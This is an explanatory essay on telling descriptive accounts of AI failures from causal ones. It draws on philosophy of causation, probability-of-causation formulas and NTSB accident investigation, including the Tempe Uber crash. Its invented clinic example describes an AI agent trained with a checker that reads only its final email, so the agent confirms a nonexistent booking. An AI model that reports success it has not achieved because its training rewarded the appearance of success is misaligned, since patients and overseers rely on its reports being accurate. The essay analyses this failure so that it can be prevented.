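# What counts as an adequate explanation of a deployed AI system's failure

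## What does explaining an AI system's failure involve?

A deployed AI system fails when it does something harmful, unlawful or contrary to its purpose. The company that built or ran it usually publishes an account of the failure. A *descriptive account* states what the system and the people around it did, and in what order. A *causal explanation* identifies what made the difference between the failure and the outcome that should have occurred. A long, careful description can look like an explanation. The distinction is easiest to see when both concern the same event, as in the invented example that follows.

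A hospital clinic runs an AI system that answers patients' emails and manages the appointment calendar. One Monday a patient writes that she cannot come for her scan on Thursday and asks for another date. At 9:02 the system cancels Thursday's appointment. At 9:03 it sends the calendar software a request to book the 14th. At 9:04 it emails the patient to confirm a scan on the 14th. When she arrives, the clinic has no booking for her. The next free slot is five weeks away, and by then her illness has advanced.

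All of this is accurate to the minute, but a reader still cannot tell why the system confirmed a booking that did not exist, or whether it will do so again.

On the morning of this same event, the calendar software received more requests than it could handle, and when overloaded it returns a blank reply where it should return an error message. The AI system treated the blank reply as a confirmation. Engineers later reran the exchange many times with a proper error message in place of the blank, and in nearly every run the system told the patient that it had not yet found a date. During the system's development, an automatic checker had scored its practice conversations by reading only the final email, never the calendar, so a false confirmation scored as well as a real one. The clinic used to compare each day's confirmations with the calendar overnight, but a manager stopped this in the spring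 because it raised too many false alarms.

This version gives fewer times and more alternatives. Nearly every sentence implies something about what would have happened otherwise. For example, if the overnight comparison had been running, someone would have phoned the patient on Tuesday. An explanation needs claims of this kind, though philosophers disagree about what makes them true, and an account can be full of them and still be wrong.

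### Why no line of code need be wrong

If a programmer had written the clinic's system by hand, investigators could look for the faulty line, perhaps an instruction to proceed whenever the reply contains no error message, and someone could correct it. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), accountability for ordinary software often relies on clear specifications, audit logs, and formal verification, which means mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires.

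Most current AI models have no such line of code. They learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. *Training* sets the weights. The network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. A language model first learns to predict text this way. Developers then refine it, often by giving its outputs a *reward*, a score that training uses to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

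What the clinic's model did with the blank reply came from its weights, which nobody wrote. The code that trained and ran the network could be flawless. The problem was a score that measured something slightly different from what the clinic wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a general problem in which the mathematical objective used in training often captures only part of what developers intend.

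Inspecting the finished network is not enough to explain a failure either. As the network processes an input, each layer computes a set of numbers, called *activations*, from the layer before. Engineers with full access can record every activation, but working out what the activations represent is much harder, because a model has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and spreads any piece of information across many units. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

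Written programs also tend to do the same thing twice, and language models often don't. A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the draw as a weighted random choice under the control of a setting called temperature. In the standard formula, a token with raw score $z_i$ gets the probability

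$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that only two continuations are in play at the clinic, one that begins a confirmation (score 2) and one that begins an apology (score 1). At a temperature of 1 the confirmation has a probability of about 73%. At 0.5 it has about 88%. At zero the system should, in theory, always choose the confirmation.

Developers choose that randomness because it makes replies more varied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes it from unintended variation caused by the machinery running the model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this unintended variation across different chips and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). Token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. The clinic's 73% is in that second range.

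If an engineer tries to reproduce the failure by resending the patient's email once and gets an apology, the fault may still be there, since there was already a 27% chance of an apology. Often an explanation has to account for a rate, such as why the system confirms nonexistent bookings in 73 runs out of 100 when it should do so in none.

The model is also only one part of what fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI *system* as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The clinic's system is also an *AI agent*, which means it plans and acts over several steps with little human oversight, using tools such as a browser or, here, a calendar. Many agents write out a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that the model produces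 before it answers or acts. A *transcript* records the inputs, reasoning text, actions and results of one run. The clinic's transcript would show the blank reply followed directly by the confirmation, but the checker and the manager would not appear in it.

### Four places where a cause may lie

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an agent's failure as the end of a chain of causes, an idea taken from the study of human error in fields such as aviation. Its categories, slightly rearranged, give four places to look for causes.

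**The situation and inputs** are everything that reached the model during the run, including the patient's email, the developer's standing instructions and the blank reply. Ezell and colleagues list many ways these can go wrong, such as an ambiguous task, a tool that is down, or a web page with false or malicious text. Causes here are usually the easiest to establish if someone kept the logs.

**The model's internal processing.** Part of explaining the failure at the clinic is finding what the network computed between the blank reply and the confirmation. Ezell and colleagues classify an agent's errors by the function that broke down: observation, understanding, decision-making or action. The blank reply may have had no influence on the output, which would be an error of observation, or the model may have processed it as a sign of success, which would be an error of understanding. Cancelling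 Thursday's appointment before securing a new date looks like a bad decision whatever the reply meant. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe visible behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind. "The model misunderstood the reply" therefore classifies the error without identifying the computation that produced it.

**Training.** Some causes lie in how the model was trained, such as the use of a checker that didn't consult the calendar. Such a cause can account for a whole class of failures, since the same weights serve every user. It is also hard to test. The direct test would be to retrain the model with a better checker and see whether the false confirmations stop, but developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Investigators will more often have to rely on smaller experiments or inference.

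Some causes lie in the **organisation**, where people chose the checker, connected the calendar and stopped the overnight comparison. To find them, an investigator needs records that no transcript contains. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists design changes made after release, documented safeguards, oversight structures and how decisions get approved.

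Some factors fit more than one category. Ezell and colleagues group an agent's standing instructions with its training because both stay the same from one use to the next, but the instructions are just as much an input. Similarly, a reward is part of the system and also encodes the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category best points to a fix, which seems right when the categories are used to search for causes, but would be a poor way to assign blame.

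The missed scan has a true cause in each of the four places, so they don't compete as explanations. A proper error message, a model that handled blank replies differently, or the overnight comparison would have prevented it, and a better checker probably would have too. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding elements whose removal avoids a failure from finding elements that reproduce it. Neither answer can be deduced from the other. Removing the blank reply would have prevented the missed scan, but a blank reply sent to a model with different training might do no harm.

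Which causes matter also depends on the outcome being explained. The overnight comparison would have rescued the scan but would not have stopped the false email.

### Who wants the explanation, and what for

Anyone who designs an explanation has to know who will receive it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) makes this point about autonomous machines in general. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses a common list of audiences: users, developers, deployers, regulators and the people a system affects. These audiences want different things from an explanation after a failure.

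Engineers want to repair the system, so an explanation is good enough for them once it identifies something to change and a way to check that the change worked. At the clinic, the quickest repair is to make the calendar return a proper error. That might be all the clinic ever needs, but it leaves the model unchanged, and the model could still mishandle an odd reply from another tool.

The patient wants redress, and details about activations will not give it to her. She needs to know that the mistake was not hers and who must answer for it. *Follow the Norm* (2026) adopts a definition of accountability in which whoever acted must explain and justify what they did to a body with the power to question and judge them. It also mentions an old obstacle, the "problem of many hands". When a software vendor, a model developer and a hospital all contributed to a failure, each can blame the others.

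A court has to assign liability, so it examines people's conduct, such as whether the manager knew what the overnight comparison was for and whether the developer warned the clinic about blank replies. A cause in training may be decisive for an engineer but matter in court only if someone was careless about it.

Regulators mostly want to prevent failures. If forty hospitals use the same model, the checker matters to them far more than one clinic's overloaded calendar. Sidhu and colleagues also consider prevention the main goal of analysing incidents, but they find no consensus on what an incident report is for. A report might supply enough information to establish causes, or it might only flag events that deserve a proper investigation, and it would need different contents for each purpose.

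The public wants to know whether to trust such systems, which takes a short account in plain language and some reason to believe it.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to write these differences into an engineering standard. The draft standard sets a separate scale of transparency, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. For the user of a robot, level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" in text or speech. For an accident investigator, level 3 requires a time-stamped log, in a standard format, of what the robot sensed, what commands it received, what it did and its high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions. Under the draft, a robot can score well for one group and badly for another.

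So no single document is likely to satisfy everyone. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the level of detail that helps a developer may overwhelm a user, while a version simple enough for the user may fall short of what a regulator requires. The patient's letter and the engineer's report can differ completely in wording and detail, but they should never contradict each other about the cause of the missed scan, which is the same for every reader.

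### Explaining a failure and explaining a decision

Much of the research on "explainable AI" concerns ordinary decisions. In one example from Martens and colleagues, an AI system rejects a person's loan application. A useful explanation might be that the system would have accepted the application if the person's income had been $200 higher. The system worked as the lender intended, and the applicant learns which input to change.

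The same method gives an odd result in the clinic case. If the patient had phoned to check her booking, she would have discovered the mistake in time. That is true, but it puts the burden on the one person who did nothing wrong. An applicant who is refused a loan may need only an accurate account of how the system reached its result. After a failure, that process is itself in question, so the inquiry must also explain why the system worked that way and why nobody caught the problem.

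The explainer's position also changes after a failure, because the organisation giving the explanation may have helped cause it. This strengthens the temptation to cherry-pick. Martens and colleagues warn of cherry-picked explanations, such as a bank citing income and job tenure while hiding that a different gender would have reversed the decision. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders. A clinic could mislead people without saying anything false if it blamed the overloaded calendar and left out the overnight comparison.

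## What makes an account causal rather than descriptive?

If the clinic published every email, every reply from the calendar, and every activation the network computed that Monday morning, the record would be complete. Readers would still have to work out which of those billions of numbers mattered.

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton imagines a similar problem with a car that belches black smoke. God gives the owner a complete explanation: the facts and laws of nature that together guarantee the smoke. This may not help with the repair, because many causes of the smoke also keep the engine running, and removing one might just stop the engine. It would be more useful to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

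A log contains even less than God's explanation because it lists events without the laws that connect them. The order of events is a poor substitute for those laws. A barometer drops before a storm because air pressure causes both, but a log of the two events would look the same if the barometer's drop had caused the storm.

### Choosing the contrast

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash on an icy road, at a blind corner, with a bald tyre, a drunk driver and another car approaching. If any one of these had been absent, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each has its own causes, going back at least as far as the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody can report a history this large in full, so every explanation is partial.

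A questioner can show which causes they want to know about by naming a *contrast*, an outcome that did not happen. Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He answers that Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it doesn't answer the question because it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. For Lewis, a good answer cites a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative.

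Lipton thinks this condition is too permissive. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. It would still meet Lewis's condition, though, since an invitation to Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton proposes looking for a cause that was present in the actual case and had no counterpart in the contrasting one. He compares this to a controlled experiment, but admits that it is too simple as it stands, because real cases seldom differ in only one respect.

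A self-driving vehicle passes a school bus stopped with its lights flashing, although it stopped for another bus ten minutes earlier and the human driver in the next lane stops for this one. If the sun was low behind both buses, glare doesn't explain why the vehicle stopped for one and not the other. Glare could well explain why the vehicle passed the bus when the human driver stopped, if it affects cameras more than eyes. An account that says only "glare caused the incident" might be right about one of these contrasts and wrong about the other.

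### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing two buses can suggest a cause, but the buses will differ in a dozen ways. It is better to change one factor and leave the rest alone. The philosopher James Woodward and others have built a theory of causation on this idea, called interventionism. Roughly, one factor causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for the right way, which Woodward calls an *intervention*:

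1. The intervention alone sets the factor's value, overriding whatever normally sets it.
2. It does not affect the outcome by any route that bypasses the factor.
3. Nothing that brought about the intervention affects the outcome by such a route either.
4. It leaves the other causes of the outcome as they were.

These conditions are easy to violate by accident. The clinic's engineers replaced the calendar's blank reply with an error message. If the message had also included the words "apologise to the patient", it would have changed the outcome by a second route, much as a placebo effect can make a useless drug look effective. If the engineers had made the replacement only at night, when the calendar was quiet, the quiet could have caused the improvement.

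The same idea separates observing a value from setting it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, writes setting as "do". A storm is more likely when the barometer reads low, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand does not make it any likelier:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) > P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = P(\text{storm})$$

A log gives only the probability that a system fails when a condition is observed. Finding the probability that it would fail if someone introduced that condition requires an experiment, or enough background knowledge to work out what the experiment would have shown.

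Under interventionism, omissions can be causes, which matters for explaining failures of supervision. If a gardener doesn't water a plant and it dies, the failure to water is a cause, because watering would have changed the outcome. Some rival theories require a continuous physical process that carries energy or momentum from cause to effect, and no such process connects the failure to water with the plant's death. Under such a theory, an inquiry at the clinic could not count the absence of the overnight comparison, which a manager had stopped, as a cause. That seems a good reason to prefer interventionism for this purpose.

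Critics object that interventionism is circular, since all four conditions use the word "cause" or something like it. According to the encyclopedia, the theory indeed cannot reduce causation to anything simpler. But engineers can test whether the blank reply caused the false confirmation without already knowing the answer. The causal knowledge they need is about other things, such as what else the replacement message might do.

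### When the but-for test fails

Courts often use a simpler rule, the *but-for test*, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test usually works, but it fails when two factors are each enough to produce the outcome, a situation called overdetermination.

Suppose the vehicle is programmed to drive past a stopped school bus if its software's confidence that the bus is signalling is below 0.5, *or* if a remote helper looking through the cameras says the bus is not signalling. The bus was signalling, but the confidence was 0.4 and the helper wrongly said it was not. The third column of the table gives the vehicle's behaviour under this rule, and the last column gives its behaviour under a stricter rule that requires both conditions.

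| Confidence | Helper's answer | Passes under the "or" rule? | Passes under an "and" rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | "no" | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | "yes" | yes | no |
| 0.6 | "no" | yes | no |
| 0.6 | "yes" | no | no |

If the confidence had been 0.6, the vehicle would still have driven past the bus because the helper said "no". If the helper had said "yes", the low confidence would still have sent it past. Under the but-for test, then, neither factor is a cause, and the failure has no cause. If one company made the camera software and another employed the helper, each could truthfully say that its mistake made no difference.

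Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of a definition that he and Pearl developed to handle such cases. All three start by writing the situation as equations. Let $L = 1$ if the confidence is low, $N = 1$ if the helper says "no", and $V = 1$ if the vehicle passes. The "or" rule is then

$$V = \max(L, N)$$

and in the actual event all three variables equal 1.

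In the 2001 and 2005 versions, an investigator may apply the but-for test in an imagined situation where other variables take different values, within certain limits. If the helper had said "yes", $N$ would be 0 and $V$ would equal $L$. The vehicle would then pass with low confidence and stop with high confidence, so low confidence counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the helper's answer.

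Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because the investigator may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Raising the confidence with $N$ held at 1 doesn't make the vehicle stop, and neither does correcting the helper with $L$ held at 1. The vehicle stops only when both are changed, so the cause is the pair, and each factor is "part of a cause". A further condition excludes unnecessary factors. Without it, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

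For a failure report, the 2015 verdict seems more useful because engineers can tell from it that repairing either factor alone would not have stopped this vehicle. It also distinguishes the two rules in the table. Under the "and" rule, each factor passes the ordinary but-for test and is a cause in its own right according to all three versions.

Suppose the programmers had written the software to read the helper's answer only when the confidence is 0.5 or higher. Every entry in the "or" column stays the same, but in this event the software never read the answer, so the helper's mistake had no effect. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. To count Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's, the investigator adds variables for which rock hit.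 For the vehicle, the extra variables would record which condition triggered the manoeuvre. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that the helper's answer triggered nothing, then raising the confidence makes the vehicle stop. Low confidence is now a cause under all three versions, and the helper's answer is not.

Two vehicles can receive the same inputs, behave identically in every situation, and still fail from different causes. An investigator has to look inside the software to tell the causes apart.

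These verdicts also depend on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern shows that in a forest fire started by both lightning and a dropped match, adding variables for how the fire came about turns each from "part of a cause" into a full cause. He regards this as a strength of his definition, but says he knows of no way to prove any definition right. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and compares twelve definitions of his own. The definitions differ on when to use the word "cause" but not on the entries in the table. An investigator therefore doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle on one, because a report that publishes the rule and the table gives readers what they need under any of them.

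### Causes that only raise the odds

The table assumes that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. Suppose instead that engineers simulate the approach to the bus many times, with small random variations. The vehicle passes the bus in 30% of runs with a low sun behind the bus and in 5% of runs with the sun overhead. If a real vehicle has passed a bus at sunset, how likely is it that the low sun was necessary for that failure?

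Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did in fact occur. A common estimate of it is the *excess risk ratio*:

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.05}{0.30} \approx 0.83$$

In 100 runs with a low sun, 30 fail. If the sun had been overhead in those same runs, about 5 would have failed. If those 5 are among the 30, the low sun was necessary for the other 25, or 83% of the failures.

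Tian and Pearl show that this reasoning needs two assumptions. One, called monotonicity, is that the low sun never prevents a failure that would otherwise have happened. This assumption would fail if glare sometimes made the vehicle slow down, giving it time to detect the flashing lights. Some of the 5 failures under an overhead sun would then not be among the 30 under a low sun, and the low sun would be responsible for more than 25 of those 30. Without monotonicity, 0.83 is only a lower bound, and with these figures the upper bound is 1.

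The other assumption is that there is no *confounding*, meaning nothing else affects both the factor and the outcome. In a simulation, engineers can ensure this by choosing the sun's position at random. On real roads, a low sun often coincides with rush hour, when lorries block the cameras. Suppose the 30% and 5% came from road records, and the low-sun encounters would have failed 15% of the time even with the sun overhead, because of the lorries. Then the low sun was necessary for only half of the failures that occurred under it, since (0.30 − 0.15)/0.30 is 0.5. Engineers can't repeat a real low-sun encounter with the sun overhead, but Tian and Pearl give a formula that corrects the estimate by combining ordinary records with experimental data.

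An example with invented figures shows how misleading the excess risk ratio can be. A man has died after choosing to take a drug, and his family sues the manufacturer. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 people not given it. The excess risk ratio is (16 − 14)/16, or 0.125, which appears to favor the manufacturer. But among people who made their own choice, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. According to the experiment, if none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, 14 per 1,000 would have died, or 28 in all. The non-users account for all 28, so no one who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability of necessity is 1. The experiment averaged over everyone, including terminal patients, who avoided the drug when free to choose. A failure rate averaged over a set of tests can mislead in the same way about one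 particular failure, which is a reason to rerun a system from the recorded circumstances of that failure.

Necessity is also only half of the matter. Tian and Pearl define a *probability of sufficiency*, the chance that adding the factor would produce a failure where there had been neither. Under the same two assumptions it is

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} \approx 0.26$$

The low sun was probably necessary for this failure, but most vehicles facing a low sun will still stop. An engineer who saw only the 0.83 figure might expect far more failures at sunset than will occur.

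Some failures come in degrees, from a near miss to an injury to a death. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends this kind of calculation to ordered outcomes and derives bounds for cases where some assumptions fail.

All of this treats chance as ignorance about conditions that were fixed at the time. Tian and Pearl warn that the approach breaks down where chance is intrinsic, as in quantum mechanics. A language model's random draws usually come from an ordinary computer program and are fixed in principle, but developers may not keep the information needed to repeat them. In such cases, a report can use Lewis's view of causation to make a weaker claim, that the outcome would have been much less probable without the cause. Saying "the low sun raised the risk from 5% to 30%" requires no assumption about what this particular run would have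 done, though it still requires assuming that there is no confounding. If the report gives both rates, readers can calculate the rest.

### How deep to go

An engineer may learn very little from the statement "The vehicle passed the bus because its confidence was below 0.5", even if it is true. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that an explanation has to answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions, and that a deeper one answers them correctly under a wider range of changes. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to the time it takes, but it fails on Mars. Newton's laws also work there because they include the planet's mass and radius, which are treated as constant in Galileo's law. In the same way, an account of how the vehicle's confidence depends on the sun's angle, rain and distance would cover many streets besides the one where it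 failed. However, Hitchcock and Woodward note that a rule of thumb is sometimes more accurate within its own small domain than the deeper theory.

Engineers have a version of this standard for broken machines. In *Procedure for assessing the quality of explanations in failure analysis*, González Barman (2022) rewrites an explanation as structural equations like the one for the bus, then checks whether they can be used to answer the relevant what-if questions. The procedure is meant to find weak points in an explanation, compare it with competing ones and recommend design changes. He applies it to a broken vehicle shaft and a collapse at a convention centre. The quality of an explanation matters to engineers because they redesign whatever it identifies as the cause. After the 2010 BP oil spill, for example, the finding that a blowout preventer had malfunctioned was a main reason for efforts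 to build better ones (González Barman and van Eck, 2021, *IBE in engineering science*).

### Six tests

None of these works contains a checklist for reports on AI failures. The following six tests are a synthesis of what they require.

1. **Facts.** The statements about what happened are true, and the explainer has evidence for them. Lewis points out that a correct guess is still a defective explanation.
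2. **Contrast.** The account states what should have happened instead.
3. **Difference-making.** Evidence shows that changing the named factor would have changed the outcome or its probability. If several factors were each enough, the account says what changing them together would have done.
4. **Rivals.** The account considers other plausible causes and gives grounds for rejecting them or for including them alongside the first.
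5. **Depth.** The account reaches causes that someone could change. This is narrower than depth in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, since a theory of glare could be very deep without giving anyone something to repair.
6. **Prediction.** The account implies when the failure will recur and whether the proposed fix will work, in enough detail that events could prove it wrong.

Imagine that the company whose vehicle passed the bus publishes this statement:

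> At 7:42 a.m. our vehicle approached a school bus with flashing lights. It should have stopped. Its confidence that the bus was signalling was 0.4. A remote helper told it that the bus was not signalling, and it drove past at 12 miles per hour. The helper's mistake caused the incident. We have retrained all our helpers.

If the details are accurate, the statement passes the tests of facts and contrast. It also passes the depth test, at least narrowly, because a company can change how it trains its helpers. It fails the difference-making test because, under the "or" rule, a vehicle with a confidence of 0.4 drives past the bus regardless of what the helper says. It fails the rivals test because the story includes the low confidence but the conclusion leaves it out. The statement also implies that retraining will prevent a repeat, but the table shows that this is false for any bus that the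 vehicle detects as poorly as this one.

Replacing "or" with "and" in the software would make the vehicle stop in two more of the four situations in the table, but with that morning's inputs it would still pass the bus. A better account would explain that both conditions held, that the vehicle would have stopped only if both had been different, and why the confidence was so low. It would also include a fix for each condition, or a rule under which these inputs no longer lead the vehicle past a bus, and the results when engineers tried it.

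### Two objections

Leake (1991) argues that no fixed standard can settle whether an explanation is good, because explanations serve such different purposes. An example from Lipton seems to support this. A peasant may blame a famine in India on the drought, while a World Health Organization official may blame it on the government's failure to store enough food.

Lipton's own analysis, though, shows that the two answer different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine this year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why it struck India and not other countries that also had a drought. Once someone has chosen the contrast, what made the difference does not depend on the audience. Similarly, some of the faults Lewis lists in explanations depend on the recipient, such as telling people what they already know or giving them too much detail, while others, such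 as saying something false, do not. Leake is right about the depth test, since a helper's supervisor may be unable to change a cause that a regulator can. But an explanation that names a factor that made no difference is bad for both of them.

The other objection is that picking out "the" cause is a value judgment. Lewis largely agrees. If one person blames the crash on the bald tyre, another on the driver's drunkenness and a third on his bad upbringing, Lewis thinks these people agree about the causal history, which includes all three factors, but differ about which part matters most for some purpose, perhaps because it is the easiest to remedy or the most blameworthy.

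The six tests mostly avoid this problem because they don't require a single cause. Whether a factor made a difference is a question of fact. If repainting the vehicle would have changed nothing, its colour wasn't a cause, whatever anyone's values. Values do enter with the contrast, since "it should have stopped" is a traffic rule rather than an observation. They also enter with omissions, because countless people failed to prevent the vehicle from passing the bus, and investigators will name only those they think had some duty to prevent it. Readers can dispute both choices if the account states them openly. The company's statement about the helper doesn't give them that chance, because it presents a decision about whom to blame as a finding about what happened.

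## How do accident investigators establish causes?

In aviation, one body investigates what caused an accident, and courts or regulators decide separately who was at fault. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Its current edition is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under the annex, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and every country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates accidents on roads, railways, ships and pipelines.

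### From wreckage to recommendations

An investigation starts with securing the evidence. The country where an aircraft crashed must protect the wreckage and photograph anything that might disappear. The investigator in charge has unrestricted control over the wreckage and the flight recorders, which only qualified people may handle.

The companies that built and operated the aircraft know it best, but they also have the most to lose. In the US, they join the investigation as *parties*. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties supply technical experts, who report to the NTSB, and may not send lawyers. Each group of specialists writes a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy before it goes into a public file called the docket. The NTSB excludes the parties from its analysis, but they can submit their own proposed causes, which also become public.

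After about a month, the NTSB issues a preliminary report. It contains only facts, and the NTSB's *Media Resources* warns journalists not to use them to speculate about the cause. ICAO recommends a similar report within 30 days for accidents that attract wide attention, partly so that the information in circulation is accurate. Publishing facts before causes also helps the investigation, because a cause announced in the first week would influence which evidence everyone looked for next. It also lets anyone who disputes the eventual finding start from the same record.

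Investigators then carry out tests, simulations and analysis. Under Annex 13, the countries taking part get at least 30 days to comment on a draft of the final report, and the investigators must either amend the draft or, if the commenting country prefers, attach its comments. The final report should appear within twelve months if possible. If important new evidence turns up later, the country that investigated must reopen the investigation.

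The annex defines causes loosely, as whatever "led to" the accident. It defines a *contributing factor* more exactly, as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Calling something a contributing factor is therefore a counterfactual claim about probability, such as "the low sun raised the risk from 5% to 30%". US law requires the NTSB to establish the "cause or probable cause" of an accident (quoted in Federal Register, 2017). NTSB staff draft a finding, and the Board's five members, nominated by the president, vote on it (NTSB, 2024).

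Investigators can recommend changes at any stage. A country that receives a recommendation under Annex 13 must reply within 90 days, saying what it will do or why it will do nothing.

Investigators avoid assigning blame because people may stop talking openly to them if the material they collect is used in other proceedings. The annex therefore restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements for other purposes. US law also bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

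### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Volvo SUV killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The vehicle belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was still developing it and was testing it on public roads with an employee, called the operator, in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Twenty months later, the NTSB published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that drove the vehicle, had recorded how it labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go.

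| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | not moving, partly in the SUV's lane |
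| 1.2 | bicycle | into the SUV's path |

Two features of the design help explain the predictions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing. It then relied on how objects of that type typically move, and vehicles and bicycles typically travel along their lane. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

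The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

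Investigators took the timeline from recorded data and checked the vehicle's movements against Volvo's recorders, which were separate from Uber's. The data did not include the rules that explain the timeline, so the investigators also needed to know how Uber had designed the software. They relied on Uber's account that the reason for the delay was a fear of false alarms.

Interviews were the least reliable source on one point but hard to replace on others. The operator said that her personal phone was in her bag and that she was using the vehicle's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no such use. Records from streaming companies showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip, and a camera facing her showed that she looked down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The phone was outside the camera's view,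 so the finding that she was looking at it is a strong inference. Supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the camera footage, which no log could have shown because Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation.

Tests showed that a driver could have seen the woman earlier than she appears in the video from the front of the vehicle. She becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, so a viewer might conclude that no driver could have avoided her. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same SUV slowly toward an officer who was wearing dark clothes and holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

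The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber test vehicle's crash in Arizona was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

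### Three ways to find causes in a record

Investigators have many methods for getting from a record like this to a list of causes. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of a handbook on incidents in safety-critical systems, notes that few studies have compared how useful they are. The following three methods draw attention to different things.

The psychologist James Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are *active failures*, the mistakes of people working directly with the system, such as a driver looking away. Others are *latent conditions*, weaknesses created by earlier decisions. To use the model, an investigator lists every defence that stood between the hazard and the harm, checks whether each was present and working, and traces each hole to a decision.

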